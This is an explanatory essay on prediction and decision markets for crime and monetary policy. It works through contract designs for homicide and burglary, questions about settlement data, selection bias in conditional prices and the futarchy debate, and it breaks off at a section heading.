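| | Homicides higher than today | Homicides lower than today | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
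| Moratorium | $0.30 | $0.10 | $0.40 |
| No moratorium | $0.18 | $0.42 | $0.60 |

These are not the prices in the article, which are $0.60, $0.20, $0.30 and $0.70. Those add up to $1.80, which is impossible when only one of the four contracts can pay. The prices in the table add up to $1 and keep the article's proportions within each row, so they lead to the same conclusion. The chance that homicides fall is 0.10 / 0.40 = 25% with a moratorium and 0.42 / 0.60 = 70% without one. Henderson and colleagues read the 45-point gap as a belief that the death penalty is a strong deterrent. (Just before the example, they write that a deterrent would make the chance of a fall *lower* with the death penalty. It would make it higher, as their own numbers assume.)

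A gap in probabilities doesn't show how much the expected number of homicides differs between the two policies. If traders' forecasts follow a bell curve with the same spread under both policies, chances of 25% and 70% mean that the expected numbers differ by 1.2 standard deviations. That difference is 60 homicides if the standard deviation is 50, but only 12 if it is 10.

The second design directly estimates how many homicides a moratorium would add or prevent. It uses two refundable contracts that pay $1 for each homicide in a given year, one if Illinois has the death penalty and the other if it has a moratorium. If traders expect 650 homicides with the death penalty, the first contract should cost about $650. The second should cost $715 if they think a moratorium would raise homicides by 10%, or $585 if they think it would lower them by 10%. In either case, the $65 price difference represents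 an expected difference of 65 homicides.

These contracts tie up a lot of money for a small gain. Henderson and colleagues describe a trader who has strong evidence that a city will have 505 homicides when the market price implies 500. The trader must put up $500 to make $5, and may not bother. A refund clause makes the bet even less attractive. If the moratorium has a 40% chance of happening, the expected gain falls to $2.

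In the third design, each contract covers a range of homicide rates. One might pay $1 if the rate is between 7 and 8 per 100,000 people, with a refund if Illinois does not have the death penalty that year. A full set of these contracts for each policy gives one probability distribution for the homicide rate with the death penalty and another without it. Henderson and colleagues see this as the main advantage over existing studies, which compare averages and so can miss a change in the risk of a very bad year.

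They also propose working out a distribution for the *effect* of the moratorium. They assume that the rate under a moratorium equals the rate with the death penalty plus some uncertain effect, and that the size of this effect has nothing to do with whatever else pushes homicides up or down. The variances then add:

variance under moratorium = variance with death penalty + variance of effect

Suppose the forecast homicide rate has a mean of 7.5 and a standard deviation of 1.0 with the death penalty, and a mean of 8.0 and a standard deviation of 1.25 under a moratorium. The moratorium's expected effect is a rise of 0.5, with a standard deviation of √(1.25² − 1.0²), or 0.75. If the effect follows a bell curve, there is about a 25% chance that the moratorium would lower the homicide rate. Recovering the effect's full distribution in this way is called deconvolution.

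The prices can't confirm the assumption. Traders might think the rate is equally likely to be 7 or 9 under either policy. The prices would then be the same whether the moratorium does nothing or raises the rate to 9 whenever it would have been 7 and lowers it to 7 whenever it would have been 9. The assumption could easily be wrong, since a deterrent might matter more in a violent year, when there are more potential killers to deter. The difference between the two means is safer to use because it doesn't depend on this assumption.

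With any of the three designs, traders would have little firm evidence to go on. One study that Henderson and colleagues cite estimates that each execution prevents 18 homicides, while another finds that small changes in method greatly change the result. Executions are so rare that researchers struggle to separate their effect from ordinary yearly swings in homicide, and traders would too.

### Reading an effect from an announcement

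An event study uses two ordinary markets, one that forecasts homicides and one that gives the chance of a moratorium, with no need for refunds or combined contracts. A researcher compares both prices just before and just after news about the moratorium.

Suppose traders expect *N* homicides without a moratorium and *N* + *E* with one, and put the chance of a moratorium at *p*. Their overall forecast is then *N* + *pE*. If news changes *p* and nothing else, the forecast changes by *E* times the change in *p*, so:

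effect = change in homicide forecast / change in chance of moratorium

In an example from Henderson and colleagues, the announcement of a moratorium raises the homicide forecast by 10% and the chance of a moratorium by 70 percentage points. The implied effect of a moratorium on homicides is 10% / 0.70, or about 14%. Without the market on the moratorium, an observer would mistake the 10% for the whole effect. The error would be larger if traders had expected the announcement. If they had already put the chance of a moratorium at 80%, the homicide forecast would move by only a fifth of the effect.

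Researchers can use news that only changes the chance of a policy. If a candidate who favours a moratorium wins an election, the chance of a moratorium jumps, and the homicide forecast should move with it. They can estimate the policy's effect from that movement even if the new governor never acts, whereas ordinary statistical studies have to wait for someone to adopt the policy.

The method can fail if the winner of an election plans to restrict the police's use of force as well as suspend executions, because traders would respond to both plans at once. If the forecast rises by 65 homicides and the chance of a moratorium by 70 percentage points, but 30 of those homicides reflect the expected restrictions on police, the formula gives an effect of 93 homicides although traders believe it is 50. A governor's announcement may have a similar problem, because traders may suspect that the governor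 has seen unpublished crime figures. Henderson and colleagues propose another design, Prediction Instrumental Variables, to separate a policy's effect from influences like these.

The trading itself can also make the method fail. If the chance of a moratorium moves only from 95% to 100%, an error of five homicides in the forecast becomes an error of 100 in the estimated effect. The method also relies on prices that respond within minutes, as share prices do. A small market in Illinois homicides might go days without a trade, and other news would arrive in the meantime.

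### Which number settles the bet

A contract is enforceable if traders can easily agree on what it pays. Henderson and colleagues give an example of a poorly specified contract, on the fall in "crime-related deaths in Chicago", which doesn't define a crime-related death, who counts the deaths or where Chicago ends. Even wording that looks clear can cause disputes. When the Intrade exchange offered a contract on whether Yasser Arafat would leave the Palestinian state by the end of 2005, traders argued over whether the departure of his corpse counted.

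Their improved version pays $1 for each percentage point by which Chicago's homicide rate falls, according to the FBI's initial estimate in the Uniform Crime Reports (UCR). It still doesn't specify which figure for the previous year to measure the fall from, and the FBI often revises that figure when it publishes a new one. For example, the FBI first counted 16,935 murders in the United States in 2024. Murders in 2025 were 16.8% below that count, according to the crime data analyst Jeff Asher in *Figuring Out Last Year's Crime Counts with Help From Rent* (2026). The FBI had raised its 2024 count by the time it published its full report, which put the fall at 18.1%. A contract paying $1 for each percentage point by which the national number of murders fell could therefore have paid either $16.80 or $18.10.

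The word "homicide" is ambiguous too. The FBI's main series covers murder and nonnegligent manslaughter, and Asher's calculation gives about 14,100 of these in 2025. Another table in the same FBI report lists 15,522 "homicide offenses", which include negligent manslaughter and justifiable homicide, from agencies that serve only about 90% of the population. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention keeps its own homicide count, which is also broader than the FBI's murder count (Kaste, 2026, *U.S. murder rate approaches a record low*).

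The FBI has changed its data in several ways since *Predicting Crime* appeared. In 2013 it began collecting figures under a broader definition of rape. The recorded rate went from 26.9 to 36.5 per 100,000 in a single year, so a contract on that rate would have paid out because the definition had changed.

The FBI has also been moving police agencies to a new reporting system. The old one counts only the most serious offence in each incident, so a robbery that ends in a killing counts only as a murder. The new one, the National Incident-Based Reporting System, accepts up to ten offences per incident. By 2025, 15,099 agencies used the new system and 1,976 still used the old one. The FBI converts the new data to the old format to continue its long-running series, and it publishes separate estimates based on the new data alone. It describes the two sets of figures as analogous and considers neither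 more accurate, so a contract has to name the one it will use. During the changeover in 2021, so few agencies sent usable data that the FBI now says its estimates for that year are not comparable with those for any other year. A market on the change in crime from 2020 to 2021 would have had no sound figure to settle on.

Reporting is still voluntary, and the FBI estimates the figures for agencies that send incomplete data. The 17,075 agencies that reported in 2025 served 96% of the population.

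The figures now arrive a little sooner. The FBI published its 2006 report in September 2007 and its 2025 report in August 2026, with a one-page summary a few months earlier. Independent analysts are much faster. By mid-February 2026, the Real-Time Crime Index, which collects data directly from police agencies, showed that violent crime had fallen by 10.4% in 2025 and property crime by 12.6%. The FBI's figures were 9.3% and 12.4%. Henderson and colleagues had suggested using markets to "forecast" the past by predicting statistics that the FBI had not yet published, but there is less need for that now.

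However, early crime figures can differ by source. Asher (2026) reports in *Summarizing a Historic 2025 Crime Report with Charts & Tables* that murder fell by 23% in the first half of 2026 in the FBI's preliminary data, but by 17% in a sample of 590 agencies. A contract that settles on early data therefore has to specify which source it uses.

Recorded crime also differs from actual crime, because victims don't report everything. The Justice Department surveys people about crimes they have experienced, whether or not they told the police. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Record Low Crime Rates Are Real, Not Just Reporting Bias*, the 2024 survey shows a smaller fall from the early-2020s peak than the FBI's figures do. Underreporting affects contracts on murder least, since police learn of nearly every case. For other crimes, a policy may change how much people report. If extra patrols make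 it easier to report a burglary, recorded burglaries could rise while actual burglaries fall. Traders would correctly forecast the rise, and a mayor who relied on the price would reject a policy that would reduce burglary.

Officials may care more about whether people are safe than about any single crime count. In that case, Henderson and colleagues suggest settling the contract on a poll, such as whether most residents tell Gallup that they feel safer than a year ago. The result would be easy to verify, but people's sense of safety does not always rise and fall with crime.

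### A contract on hot-spot patrols

A city is more likely to face a choice about patrols than about the death penalty. In hot-spot policing, officers repeatedly patrol the few blocks with the most crime, and a police chief might want to know whether this would reduce crime citywide.

Homicide would be a poor outcome to bet on. Philadelphia recorded 222 homicides in 2025, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If patrols prevented 5% of them, they would save 11 lives. But chance alone would typically shift a count of that size by about 15 from year to year (the square root of 222, if killings are independent). Burglaries are far more common, so chance shifts their count by a smaller percentage.

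Henderson and colleagues sketch a contract on burglaries in one part of a city, with all bets cancelled if the number of officers or patrols there moves outside a set range. Here is a fuller version for an imaginary city that has about 4,000 burglaries a year:

| Term | Wording |
|---|---|
| Patrol branch | Trades stand if, by December 1, 2027, the police chief publishes an order for three 15-minute patrols a day on each of 40 listed blocks throughout 2028 |
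| No-patrol branch | Trades stand if, by the same date, the chief publishes a decision to keep the existing patrol plan for 2028 |
| Any other decision, or none | Full refund in both branches |
| Payment | $1 for every 100 burglaries in the whole city in 2028 above 3,000, in proportion, up to a maximum of $20 |
| Source | The city police department's burglary count in the FBI's first full annual report on 2028, with one offence counted per incident; later revisions do not matter |
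| Missing or altered data | Full refund if the department sends fewer than 12 months of data, if the FBI changes its definition of burglary, or if no report appears by December 31, 2029 |
| Last trade | December 31, 2028 |

If the contract costs $10 in the no-patrol branch and $8 in the patrol branch, traders expect 4,000 burglaries without the patrols and 3,800 with them, a 5% difference. Because the contract pays only for burglaries above 3,000, its price stays low and the 5% difference in burglaries becomes a 20% difference in price. This eases the problem of traders having to put up $500 to gain $5.

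The contract counts burglaries in the whole city because burglars may move to the next street. Trading ends at the end of the year because officials see the results before the public does. In August 2026, for example, a White House official described the fall in violent crime before the FBI released its report, according to CBS News' *Violent crime plummeted in 2025, White House official says* (2026). The city's crime analysts will know the running total all year, but the chief needs only the prices from before the decision, when nobody has seen any 2028 data.

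National trends are a bigger source of noise than chance. Burglary fell by 15.8% across the country in 2025. In this city, that would mean about 630 fewer burglaries, three times the expected effect of the patrols. It would also be hard to tell afterwards what had caused the fall. ABC News' *Homicides dropped 18.1% in 2025 to the lowest rate since 1956* (2026) quotes Adam Gelb, who heads a criminal justice think tank, as saying that homicide rates were falling "in cities with very different public safety strategies".

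The exchange could remove much of this noise by paying on the difference between the city's percentage change and that of similar cities. The FBI already publishes trends by population group. In 2025, burglary fell by 15.9% in cities of 500,000 to 999,999 people and by 12.0% in cities of a million or more. The comparison would be less useful if many of the other cities began hot-spot patrols in the same year.

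The branches depend on the chief's order, so the prices also reflect the risk that officers don't carry it out. Letting trades stand only if the patrols actually take place all year would probably make the patrols look better than they are. A department short of officers would probably drop the patrols in a year when crime surged, so the surviving trades would come mostly from quiet years. The range in the contract that Henderson and colleagues sketch has a similar weakness because, as they acknowledge, a city is likely to leave its patrols alone only if crime stays roughly as it was.

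The police department in this example also supplies the crime figure used to settle bets on its own policy. Drawing on their experience as Justice Department researchers, Feucht and Sabol write in *Comment on a "Modest Proposal" for a Crime Prediction Market* that national UCR data are fairly reliable and hard for any one agency to manipulate, but that local data may contain more errors and be easier to manipulate. A department that wanted the patrols to look successful could record some burglaries as trespass or theft. The contract could require an outside auditor to compare a sample of emergency calls with the department's crime records, and refund all trades if too many burglaries were missing from the records.

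## Does the price gap between two policies measure cause and effect?

In the patrol example, burglary contracts cost $8 if the police chief orders hot-spot patrols and $10 if the chief does not. The chief can conclude that patrols would prevent 200 burglaries only if traders would learn nothing new about next year's crime from the order itself. If traders think the chief tends to order patrols when burglaries are about to rise, they will pay more for the patrol contract, and the patrols will look less useful than they are. The price gap then mixes the causal effect of the patrols with selection bias. Interest-rate markets are especially prone to this, because a central bank raises rates in response to the inflation that traders are forecasting. Supporters of decision markets think a few precautions would remove most of the bias, but critics think it affects any market that cancels bets when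 officials choose the other option.

### A rate rise that seems to raise inflation

Call the outcome with a policy *Y*₁ and the outcome without it *Y*₀. Only one of them will happen. Let E[*Y* | *A*] stand for the expected value of *Y* given *A*. The two markets forecast E[*Y*₁ | adopted] and E[*Y*₀ | not adopted]. Adding and subtracting E[*Y*₀ | adopted] splits the difference between them into two parts:

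price gap = E[*Y*₁ − *Y*₀ | adopted] + (E[*Y*₀ | adopted] − E[*Y*₀ | not adopted])

The part before the plus sign is the causal effect, averaged over the circumstances in which officials adopt the policy. The part in parentheses is the selection bias, which is the difference between what would happen without the policy in those circumstances and what happens when officials don't adopt it. No contract can pay out on E[*Y*₀ | adopted], because once a bank has raised rates, nobody can observe what inflation would have been if it had left them unchanged.

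Suppose that demand in the economy is equally likely to be strong or weak. The central bank can usually tell which, and traders cannot:

| | Strong demand | Weak demand |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation if the bank holds | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| Inflation if the bank raises | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| Chance that the bank raises | 90% | 10% |

A rise lowers inflation by half a point in either case. But nine out of ten rises happen when demand is strong, and nine out of ten holds happen when it is weak, so traders forecast:

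inflation after a rise = 0.9 × 3.5 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 3.3%

inflation after a hold = 0.1 × 4.0 + 0.9 × 2.0 = 2.2%

The price gap is +1.1 points, although the true effect is −0.5. In the cases where the bank raises rates, inflation would have averaged 3.8% without the rise, compared with 2.2% in the cases where it does not raise them, so the selection bias is 3.8 − 2.2 = 1.6 points. A bank that treated the gap as the effect would conclude that raising rates increases inflation. Economists who study past rate changes often find the same false result, which they call the price puzzle.

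Both prices in this example are good forecasts. Over many meetings, inflation would average 3.3% after rises and 2.2% after holds, so anyone who bet on a gap of −0.5 percentage points would lose money. A conditional market can therefore have an excellent forecasting record and still mislead officials about their policy's effect.

The bias vanishes if traders know the state of demand when they trade. With strong demand, the contracts trade at 3.5% for a rise and 4.0% for a hold. With weak demand, they trade at 1.5% and 2.0%. The gap is −0.5 percentage points in both cases, because traders no longer learn anything new from the bank's decision.

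However, traders have to be very sure. Here are the prices at different levels of confidence, with the bank behaving as before:

| Traders' chance of strong demand | After a rise | After a hold | Price gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.30% | 2.20% | +1.10 |
| 80% | 3.45% | 2.62% | +0.83 |
| 95% | 3.49% | 3.36% | +0.13 |
| 98% | 3.50% | 3.69% | −0.19 |
| 100% | 3.50% | 4.00% | −0.50 |

Even when traders are 95% sure that demand is strong, the gap has the wrong sign. A hold would surprise them so much that they would take it as evidence of weak demand.

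The bias is smaller if the bank responds less to demand. When traders think strong and weak demand equally likely, the gap falls to zero if the bank raises rates 62.5% of the time in strong demand and 37.5% in weak demand. Half a point is a large effect to assume for a single decision. In the Fed's FRB/US model, a quarter-point rise lowers inflation by at most 0.02 points. With an effect that small, the gap falls to zero if the bank raises rates 50.5% of the time in strong demand and 49.5% in weak demand. Almost any response to information that traders lack would therefore hide the effect of a quarter-point rise.

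### What the adoption of a policy reveals

In crime policy, the hidden factor may be the official's other plans. In the Illinois example, traders may expect more homicides because they think a moratorium on executions will weaken the deterrent to murder. Or they may think that a governor who would suspend executions is "soft on crime" and that the governor's other policies will raise the murder rate. Henderson and colleagues, who raise this possibility, call it a stereotype and point out that a Republican governor imposed the actual Illinois moratorium. But even an unfair stereotype can affect prices if traders believe it. If the price gap implies 65 extra homicides, all of them could come from the governor's other policies.

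The bias can also go in the opposite direction. A legislature may pass a tough sentencing law after a surge in murders. The law will look harmful if traders expect the surge to continue, and effective if they expect murders to fall back to normal.

In the Iowa market on the 2004 Democratic nomination, prices favoured John Edwards over John Kerry. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Five Open Questions About Prediction Markets*, explain why those prices may not have been a reason to nominate Edwards. He was behind in the delegate count and had about a 15% chance of the nomination. To win it, he would have needed to campaign very well or benefit from a shift in public opinion, and either would also have helped him in the general election. His expected vote share of 55% assumed that one of these had happened, so it did not apply if delegates switched to him just because of the prices.

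### The case against reading prices as effects

A 2015 post by the blogger Anders_H, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, used an imaginary US presidential election to show how a society that followed conditional prices could choose wrongly. Another pseudonymous blogger, Dynomight, brought the argument to more people with the 2022 essay *Prediction market does not imply causation*, which compares conditional markets with observational studies because both find correlations.

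In one example, traders bet on whether carbon emissions will rise if a climate treaty becomes law. They might expect higher emissions with the treaty even if it does nothing, because rising emissions could bring frightening weather that leads voters to demand a treaty. The exchange can rule out this reverse causation by asking about a decision next month and an outcome two years later, but that doesn't help with hidden causes. Dynomight imagines a company with a bad chief executive and a new billionaire owner who is rumoured to hate that executive enough to ruin the company out of spite. If the owner fires the executive next month, traders will conclude that the rumours are true and lower their forecast of the share price, which will make the executive look valuable. In the interest-rate example, strong demand can likewise cause both today's rate rise and inflation a year later, even though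 the later inflation can't cause the rate rise.

The distinction also matters for laws. *Conditional prediction markets are evidential, not causal* (2024) illustrates it with a made-up bill and a forecast of how many Americans will buy Crocs. The market estimates sales in worlds where the bill passes, but a legislator needs to know how passing it would affect sales in the actual world.

*Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (Dynomight, 2025) argues that the bias would remain even if officials promised to do whatever the prices recommended and so could no longer act on private information. In its example, a bent coin is equally likely to have a 20% or a 60% chance of landing heads, so the overall chance is 40%. A contract pays $1 for heads, but the seller will scan the coin first and refund the buyer unless heads is more likely than tails. The contract is worth 60 cents, because the bet stands only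 if the coin is the 60% kind. A market that decides whether to flip the coin works like a less reliable scanner, because other traders may find out which kind of coin it is and move the price.

Conditional prices can rank the options in the wrong order. Suppose coin A lands heads 60% of the time, and coin B is a trick coin with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The exchange will flip whichever coin has the higher price and refund bets on the other. If traders expect to learn which kind B is before the market closes, they will pay nearly $1 for a contract that pays $1 if B lands heads, because they get a refund if B turns out to always land tails. So B has the higher price, even though A is slightly more likely to land heads.

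Dynomight also proved that changing the payments can't solve the problem, because no payment formula can make every trader bid the outcome they expect from the policy. The proof covers any contract that gives a full refund if the closing price is below some cutoff, and otherwise pays an amount that depends on what the trader paid, the closing price and the outcome. Suppose two traders agree on how likely a refund is and on everything that could happen if the bet stands, and disagree only about how the policy would turn out in the cases where the market rejects it. Both expect the same payment from any such contract, so they will bid the same amount even though they expect different outcomes from the policy. The proof doesn't show how large the bias is or rule out other remedies, such as giving traders the officials' information. Dynomight still wants more conditional markets, but thinks officials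 should treat them like observational studies, as one uncertain piece of evidence.

### Hanson's reply: price, news, decision

Hanson has discussed selection bias since 1999 and thinks it has a narrow cause. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025), he describes it as arising when new information appears after traders set a price and someone then uses that information to decide. His long-standing remedies, a clear decision time and trading by insiders, are meant to keep new information from appearing between the price and the decision.

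A test of the coin example partly supports this. Bolton Bailey set up real markets on the two coins and announced 24 hours before the close which kind of coin B was. Before the announcement, traders priced B far above A, as Dynomight had predicted. But at the close, the prices reflected the true chances, as Dynomight acknowledged.

Dynomight responded with a version in which the problem lasts until the end. Each day, a random draw has a 1-in-30 chance of closing the market and an equal chance of revealing which kind B is, so the market is as likely to close before the news as after it. If it closes first, the exchange flips B without knowing its kind. Otherwise, it flips B only if B always lands heads. Bets on B therefore stand in 79.5% of cases and win in 59%, so the contract is worth 0.59 / 0.795, or about 74 cents. By the same arithmetic, a trick coin with only a 45% chance of being the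 heads kind would sell for 62 cents and beat coin A.

Hanson agrees that prices in both versions are badly biased and that acting on them naively would be a mistake. For a decision with no fixed date, he suggests opening a new market just before each moment when officials might act, so that no news can arrive between the price and the choice. Each market would have three options: coin A, coin B, or wait.

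The meaning of the prices is still disputed. In comments on the 2025 essay, Dynomight asked whether Hanson thought markets converge on the causal effect. Hanson answered that they converge on whichever estimate wins bets, and that decisions should use that estimate. In the interest-rate example, the estimates that win bets are 3.3% and 2.2%, and a bank that used them to choose a rate would get the direction of its policy's effect wrong.

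Hanson also argues that the bias seldom changes which option the prices favour. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he plots a company's share price if it keeps its chief executive against its share price if it dismisses them. Traders know only that the true pair of prices lies inside an oval on this plot, while the board knows the exact point. Hanson built one oval for which the conditional prices favour keeping the executive, even though the traders' information supports dismissal. For most of the other ovals he drew, the prices favour the right choice.

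These drawings assume that the board picks whichever option gives the higher share price. A central bank instead raises rates when inflation would otherwise be too high, so rate rises tend to coincide with high inflation. The bias should therefore be common in monetary policy, even if it is rare across all the decisions that someone could put to a market.

### Would the remedies work for a central bank?

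An announced date is easy to arrange because the FOMC publishes its meeting schedule in advance. An exchange could record prices a minute before the announcement, leaving almost no time for public news to arrive in between. But the FOMC would already have decided by then, using staff forecasts and a discussion that outsiders have not seen. In the interest-rate example, all of the bias comes from such private information, so a fixed date alone would not reduce it.

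Letting insiders trade would deal with private information directly. If staff who knew that demand was strong could bet, they would push the contracts towards 3.5% and 4.0%, and the gap would show the true effect. But a central bank is unlikely to let its staff profit from confidential forecasts. Hanson mentions the alternative of giving the information to traders. The Fed could publish its staff forecast a day or two before each meeting instead of afterwards.

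Even then, a decision could reveal something about the people who made it. If a rise shows that FOMC members dislike inflation more than traders had thought, traders will expect more rises later and will lower their inflation forecasts. The price gap would then exaggerate the effect of a single rise. This bias is opposite to the one from private knowledge of demand. The two might partly cancel out, but nobody could tell from the prices how large each was.

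The option to wait adds little here, because a hold already leaves the FOMC free to raise rates at the next meeting. The price gap between raising and holding measures the difference between raising rates now and perhaps raising them six weeks later, which makes an already small effect smaller.

The exchange could also split each branch by the state of the economy. Dynomight describes a design with four markets, one for each combination of firing or keeping a chief executive and recession or no recession. In the interest-rate example, separate branches for strong and weak demand would each show a gap of −0.5. The exchange would need a measure of demand that is final before the meeting, since a rate rise could affect any later measure. It would also need to split the branches by everything else that influences both the decision and inflation. Dynomight dislikes this method because researchers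 who use it on ordinary data seldom account for every such influence.

### Would they work for a legislature?

Legislators probably have less private information about the outcome than central bankers do. Few of them know more about next year's homicides than the police or the public, so private information should distort the price gap less in a market on a crime law.

Timing is harder because a bill may pass through committees and two chambers before a governor signs it, and legislators can amend it at each stage. If trades stand as long as the bill becomes law within a year, a rise in murders during that year could both help the bill pass and raise the homicide count. The exchange could instead open a market on the final text, take prices just before a scheduled vote, and refund traders if leaders postpone the vote.

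A vote also shows who controls the legislature. If a sentencing law passes narrowly, traders learn that the same majority can probably pass other crime laws. Legislators could reveal this earlier by trading on their own intentions, but they could also buy contracts to make their bills look good.

Another approach is to let bets stand only if a vote is close. Dynomight credits Hanson with this idea for markets on presidential candidates, since chance largely decides the winner of a nearly tied election. A market on a bill could likewise let bets stand only if the bill passes or fails by one or two votes, since the legislature's general leanings would then be much the same whether the bill passed or failed. But a narrow result can have effects of its own, such as a fight over its legitimacy. Party leaders also often count votes in advance and withdraw bills that would narrowly fail, so the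 bills that reach a close vote are not a random selection. The method would be less useful for the FOMC, whose votes are seldom close.

### When the market makes the decision

Under futarchy, officials have no discretion, so their private information should not matter. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, a later reply to Hanson, argues that traders' own beliefs can produce the same bias. Suppose someone proposes a giant bronze bull in Times Square that would cost half a billion dollars and slightly reduce national welfare. Traders may think that the market would approve something so wasteful only if the economy were strong. They would then pay more for contracts on welfare with the bull than without it, and the market would approve the bull. A bailout that would help the economy could fail because traders see its approval as a sign that a crisis is coming.

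The essay supports this with a model much like the interest-rate example, with good and bad times in place of strong and weak demand. In one version, the market approves the harmful statue whenever traders put the chance of good times above about 27%. But the model assumes that approval is more likely in good times than in bad ones, which is the point in dispute. If the decision depends only on prices that everyone can see, a trader who looks at them just before the close can already tell what the decision will be, and so learns nothing more about the economy from the approval itself.

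The objection is stronger when the decision depends on prices over several days, because information can arrive during that time. It is also stronger when few people trade and prices leave out much of what people know. Hanson proposes basing the decision on prices over a short period announced in advance, and paying extra for information just before that period begins.

A mistaken belief about a rejected policy can also last, because nobody loses money on it. If traders assume that a bailout means trouble, the bailout contract will trade low, the market will reject the bailout, and the exchange will refund everyone. Someone who thinks the contract is too cheap profits only if the bailout goes ahead, so they may have to buy enough to change the decision. In the discussion of Dynomight's 2025 essay, one commenter saw this as a partial defence of futarchy. Traders can safely overpay for a contract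 while they expect a refund, but not when their own purchases might put the policy into effect. They should therefore price the leading options more carefully than the unlikely ones. This helps a government choose a winner, but the price gap still doesn't reliably measure how much better the winner is.

Another reply to Dynomight, *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw*, argues that real institutions already behave somewhat randomly, so prices reflect at least part of the causal effect. (EDT is evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it would indicate as well as by what it would cause.) The reply's example is President Trump's tariff announcement. Investors expected the government to back down if share prices fell, but shares fell anyway because the government might not.

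Ordinary unpredictability doesn't help much in the interest-rate example. A bank that raises rates 90% of the time when demand is strong and 10% of the time when it is weak behaves like one that responds perfectly to demand four times out of five and otherwise tosses a coin. The gap is still +1.1. The bank would have to make three-quarters of its decisions by coin toss before the gap fell even to zero. A deliberate lottery can do better if bets stand only when the lottery makes the decision, though that has drawbacks too.

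Working markets provide little evidence on how often the bias occurs. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* cites Ford, where employees bet on whether customers would like certain car features if the company tested them. Features with low prices did much worse than the prices implied. The essay suggests selection bias as a possible cause, since employees may have assumed that Ford would test only promising ideas. But selection bias alone should not make forecasts wrong for the features that Ford did test. The researchers later learned that some features in the data had never reached customers and that Ford may have cancelled those bets, so the poor record may partly reflect how the researchers counted cancelled markets. The case is too unclear to show how large the bias was.

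### Prediction Instrumental Variables

When economists can't run an experiment, they often look for an instrumental variable, which is something that changes whether a policy happens but has no other connection with the outcome. If homicides, for example, change when the instrument does, the policy must be responsible. Events that can serve as instruments are rare. Wolfers and Zitzewitz realised that traders could bet on what would follow if such an event happened, even if it never does. They call this design Prediction Instrumental Variables, or Prediction IVs.

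Their original example is a sex scandal that ruins John Edwards's only rival. The scandal would make Edwards likelier to win the nomination without making him a better candidate. The design needs five contracts, shown here with Iowa's actual prices for the first two and invented prices for the rest:

| Contract | Price |
|---|---|
| $1 if Edwards is nominated (*P*₁) | $0.148 |
| Democratic vote share if Edwards is nominated, otherwise nothing (*P*₅) | $0.082 |
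| $1 if the scandal occurs (*P*₃) | $0.100 |
| $1 if the scandal occurs and Edwards is nominated (*P*₂) | $0.060 |
| Democratic vote share if both happen, otherwise nothing (*P*₄) | $0.0308 |

The scandal raises Edwards's chance of the nomination from 14.8% to 0.060 / 0.100 = 60%, a gain of 45.2 points. It raises the value of the vote-share contract from $0.082 to 0.0308 / 0.100 = $0.308, a gain of $0.226. The estimate divides one gain by the other:

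estimate = (*P*₄/*P*₃ − *P*₅) / (*P*₂/*P*₃ − *P*₁) = 0.226 / 0.452 = 50%

This is the expected vote share when Edwards wins *because of* the scandal. At these invented prices, the 55% in the Iowa market would have overstated how well he would do if delegates simply chose him. The estimate is sensitive to small errors, and would be 52% if *P*₄ were a tenth of a cent higher. Wolfers and Zitzewitz warn that this sensitivity could also make manipulation profitable.

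*Predicting Crime* applies the idea to the death penalty. The instrument is a Supreme Court ruling that capital punishment is unconstitutional, which would end executions in every state, regardless of its governor's other policies. The design needs only two contracts. Contract A pays $1 for each percentage point by which the homicide rate rises from 2008 to 2012 in states that have the death penalty. Contract B pays the same for states without it. The exchange refunds all trades in both contracts unless the Court bans the death penalty.

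Suppose A trades at $6 and B at $2. Traders then expect homicides to rise by 6% in the states that lose the death penalty and by 2% in the others, and the 4-point difference is taken as the effect of the ban. States with the death penalty had about 260 million people and 5.5 homicides per 100,000 in 2005, or roughly 14,000 murders, so a 4% rise would mean 560 more. Henderson and colleagues divide this by 32 executions a year and conclude that traders think each execution deters about 18 murders. One of the studies they cite also found 18, but the prices here are invented, so the match is not evidence of deterrence. The result also depends heavily on the number of executions, which the article dates to 2006 in the text and to 2007 in a footnote. With 50 executions, the same prices would imply that each deters about 11 murders.

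Comparing two groups of states removes anything that affects both equally. If the Court were likelier to ban the penalty when crime was low, for example, both prices would fall together. But the estimate still rests on several assumptions:

- **Similar trends.** Without the ban, homicide rates would have changed by the same percentage in both groups. Traders might instead expect faster growth in states with the death penalty for unrelated reasons.
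- **No other effects.** The ruling must not change homicide in some other way in one group only. States that lose the death penalty might respond with longer prison sentences, which could prevent some murders and hide a loss of deterrence.
- **An effect in proportion to executions.** Texas carried out 60% of the executions in the 2007 list. If executions deter murder, most of the extra murders should occur there, but a single contract for all death-penalty states cannot show this.
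- **A ban that resembles the actual choice.** A governor's moratorium covers one state, and the next governor can lift it. A permanent national ban might affect potential killers differently.

The exchange could test the first assumption with another pair of contracts that are cancelled if the Court bans the penalty. Suppose those trade at $3 and $2. Traders then expect a one-point difference even without a ban, which leaves three points, or 420 murders, attributable to the ban. That is about 13 murders per execution.

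### Could anyone price so remote a condition?

The Supreme Court had last halted executions nationwide in 1972, so traders in 2008 might have put the chance of a ban by 2012 at about 1%. Someone who knew that Contract A was worth $7 could buy it at $6, but the expected gain would be only one cent, because the exchange would refund the trade 99 times out of 100. The trade could also tie up the $6 for as long as four years. Few people would study homicide trends in two groups of states for that return. A sponsor could pay them to trade, but would have to pay them a lot.

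Contracts on combined events, like those in the Edwards example, would need less money up front. If the contracts paid nothing without a ban, and a ban had a 1% chance, the payment from A would be worth six cents and the payment from B two cents. An observer would divide the four-cent difference by the price of a $1 contract on the ban. The estimated effect would be 4%, or 18 murders per execution, if that contract cost one cent, but 2%, or about nine murders, if it cost two cents. Errors of this size are likely at such low prices. Wolfers and Zitzewitz show that bettors overestimate unlikely events, and in data on more than 600,000 US horse races, the error was largest for horses with less than a 5% chance.

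A more likely event would give better prices. For example, a state's supreme court might be about to rule on a sentencing law, with lawyers giving each outcome roughly even odds. Traders would have a real chance of being paid, and neighbouring states could serve as the comparison. A similar event is harder to find for monetary policy, because most things that change a central bank's decision are also evidence about the economy.

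## Would deciding some cases by lottery make the prices trustworthy?

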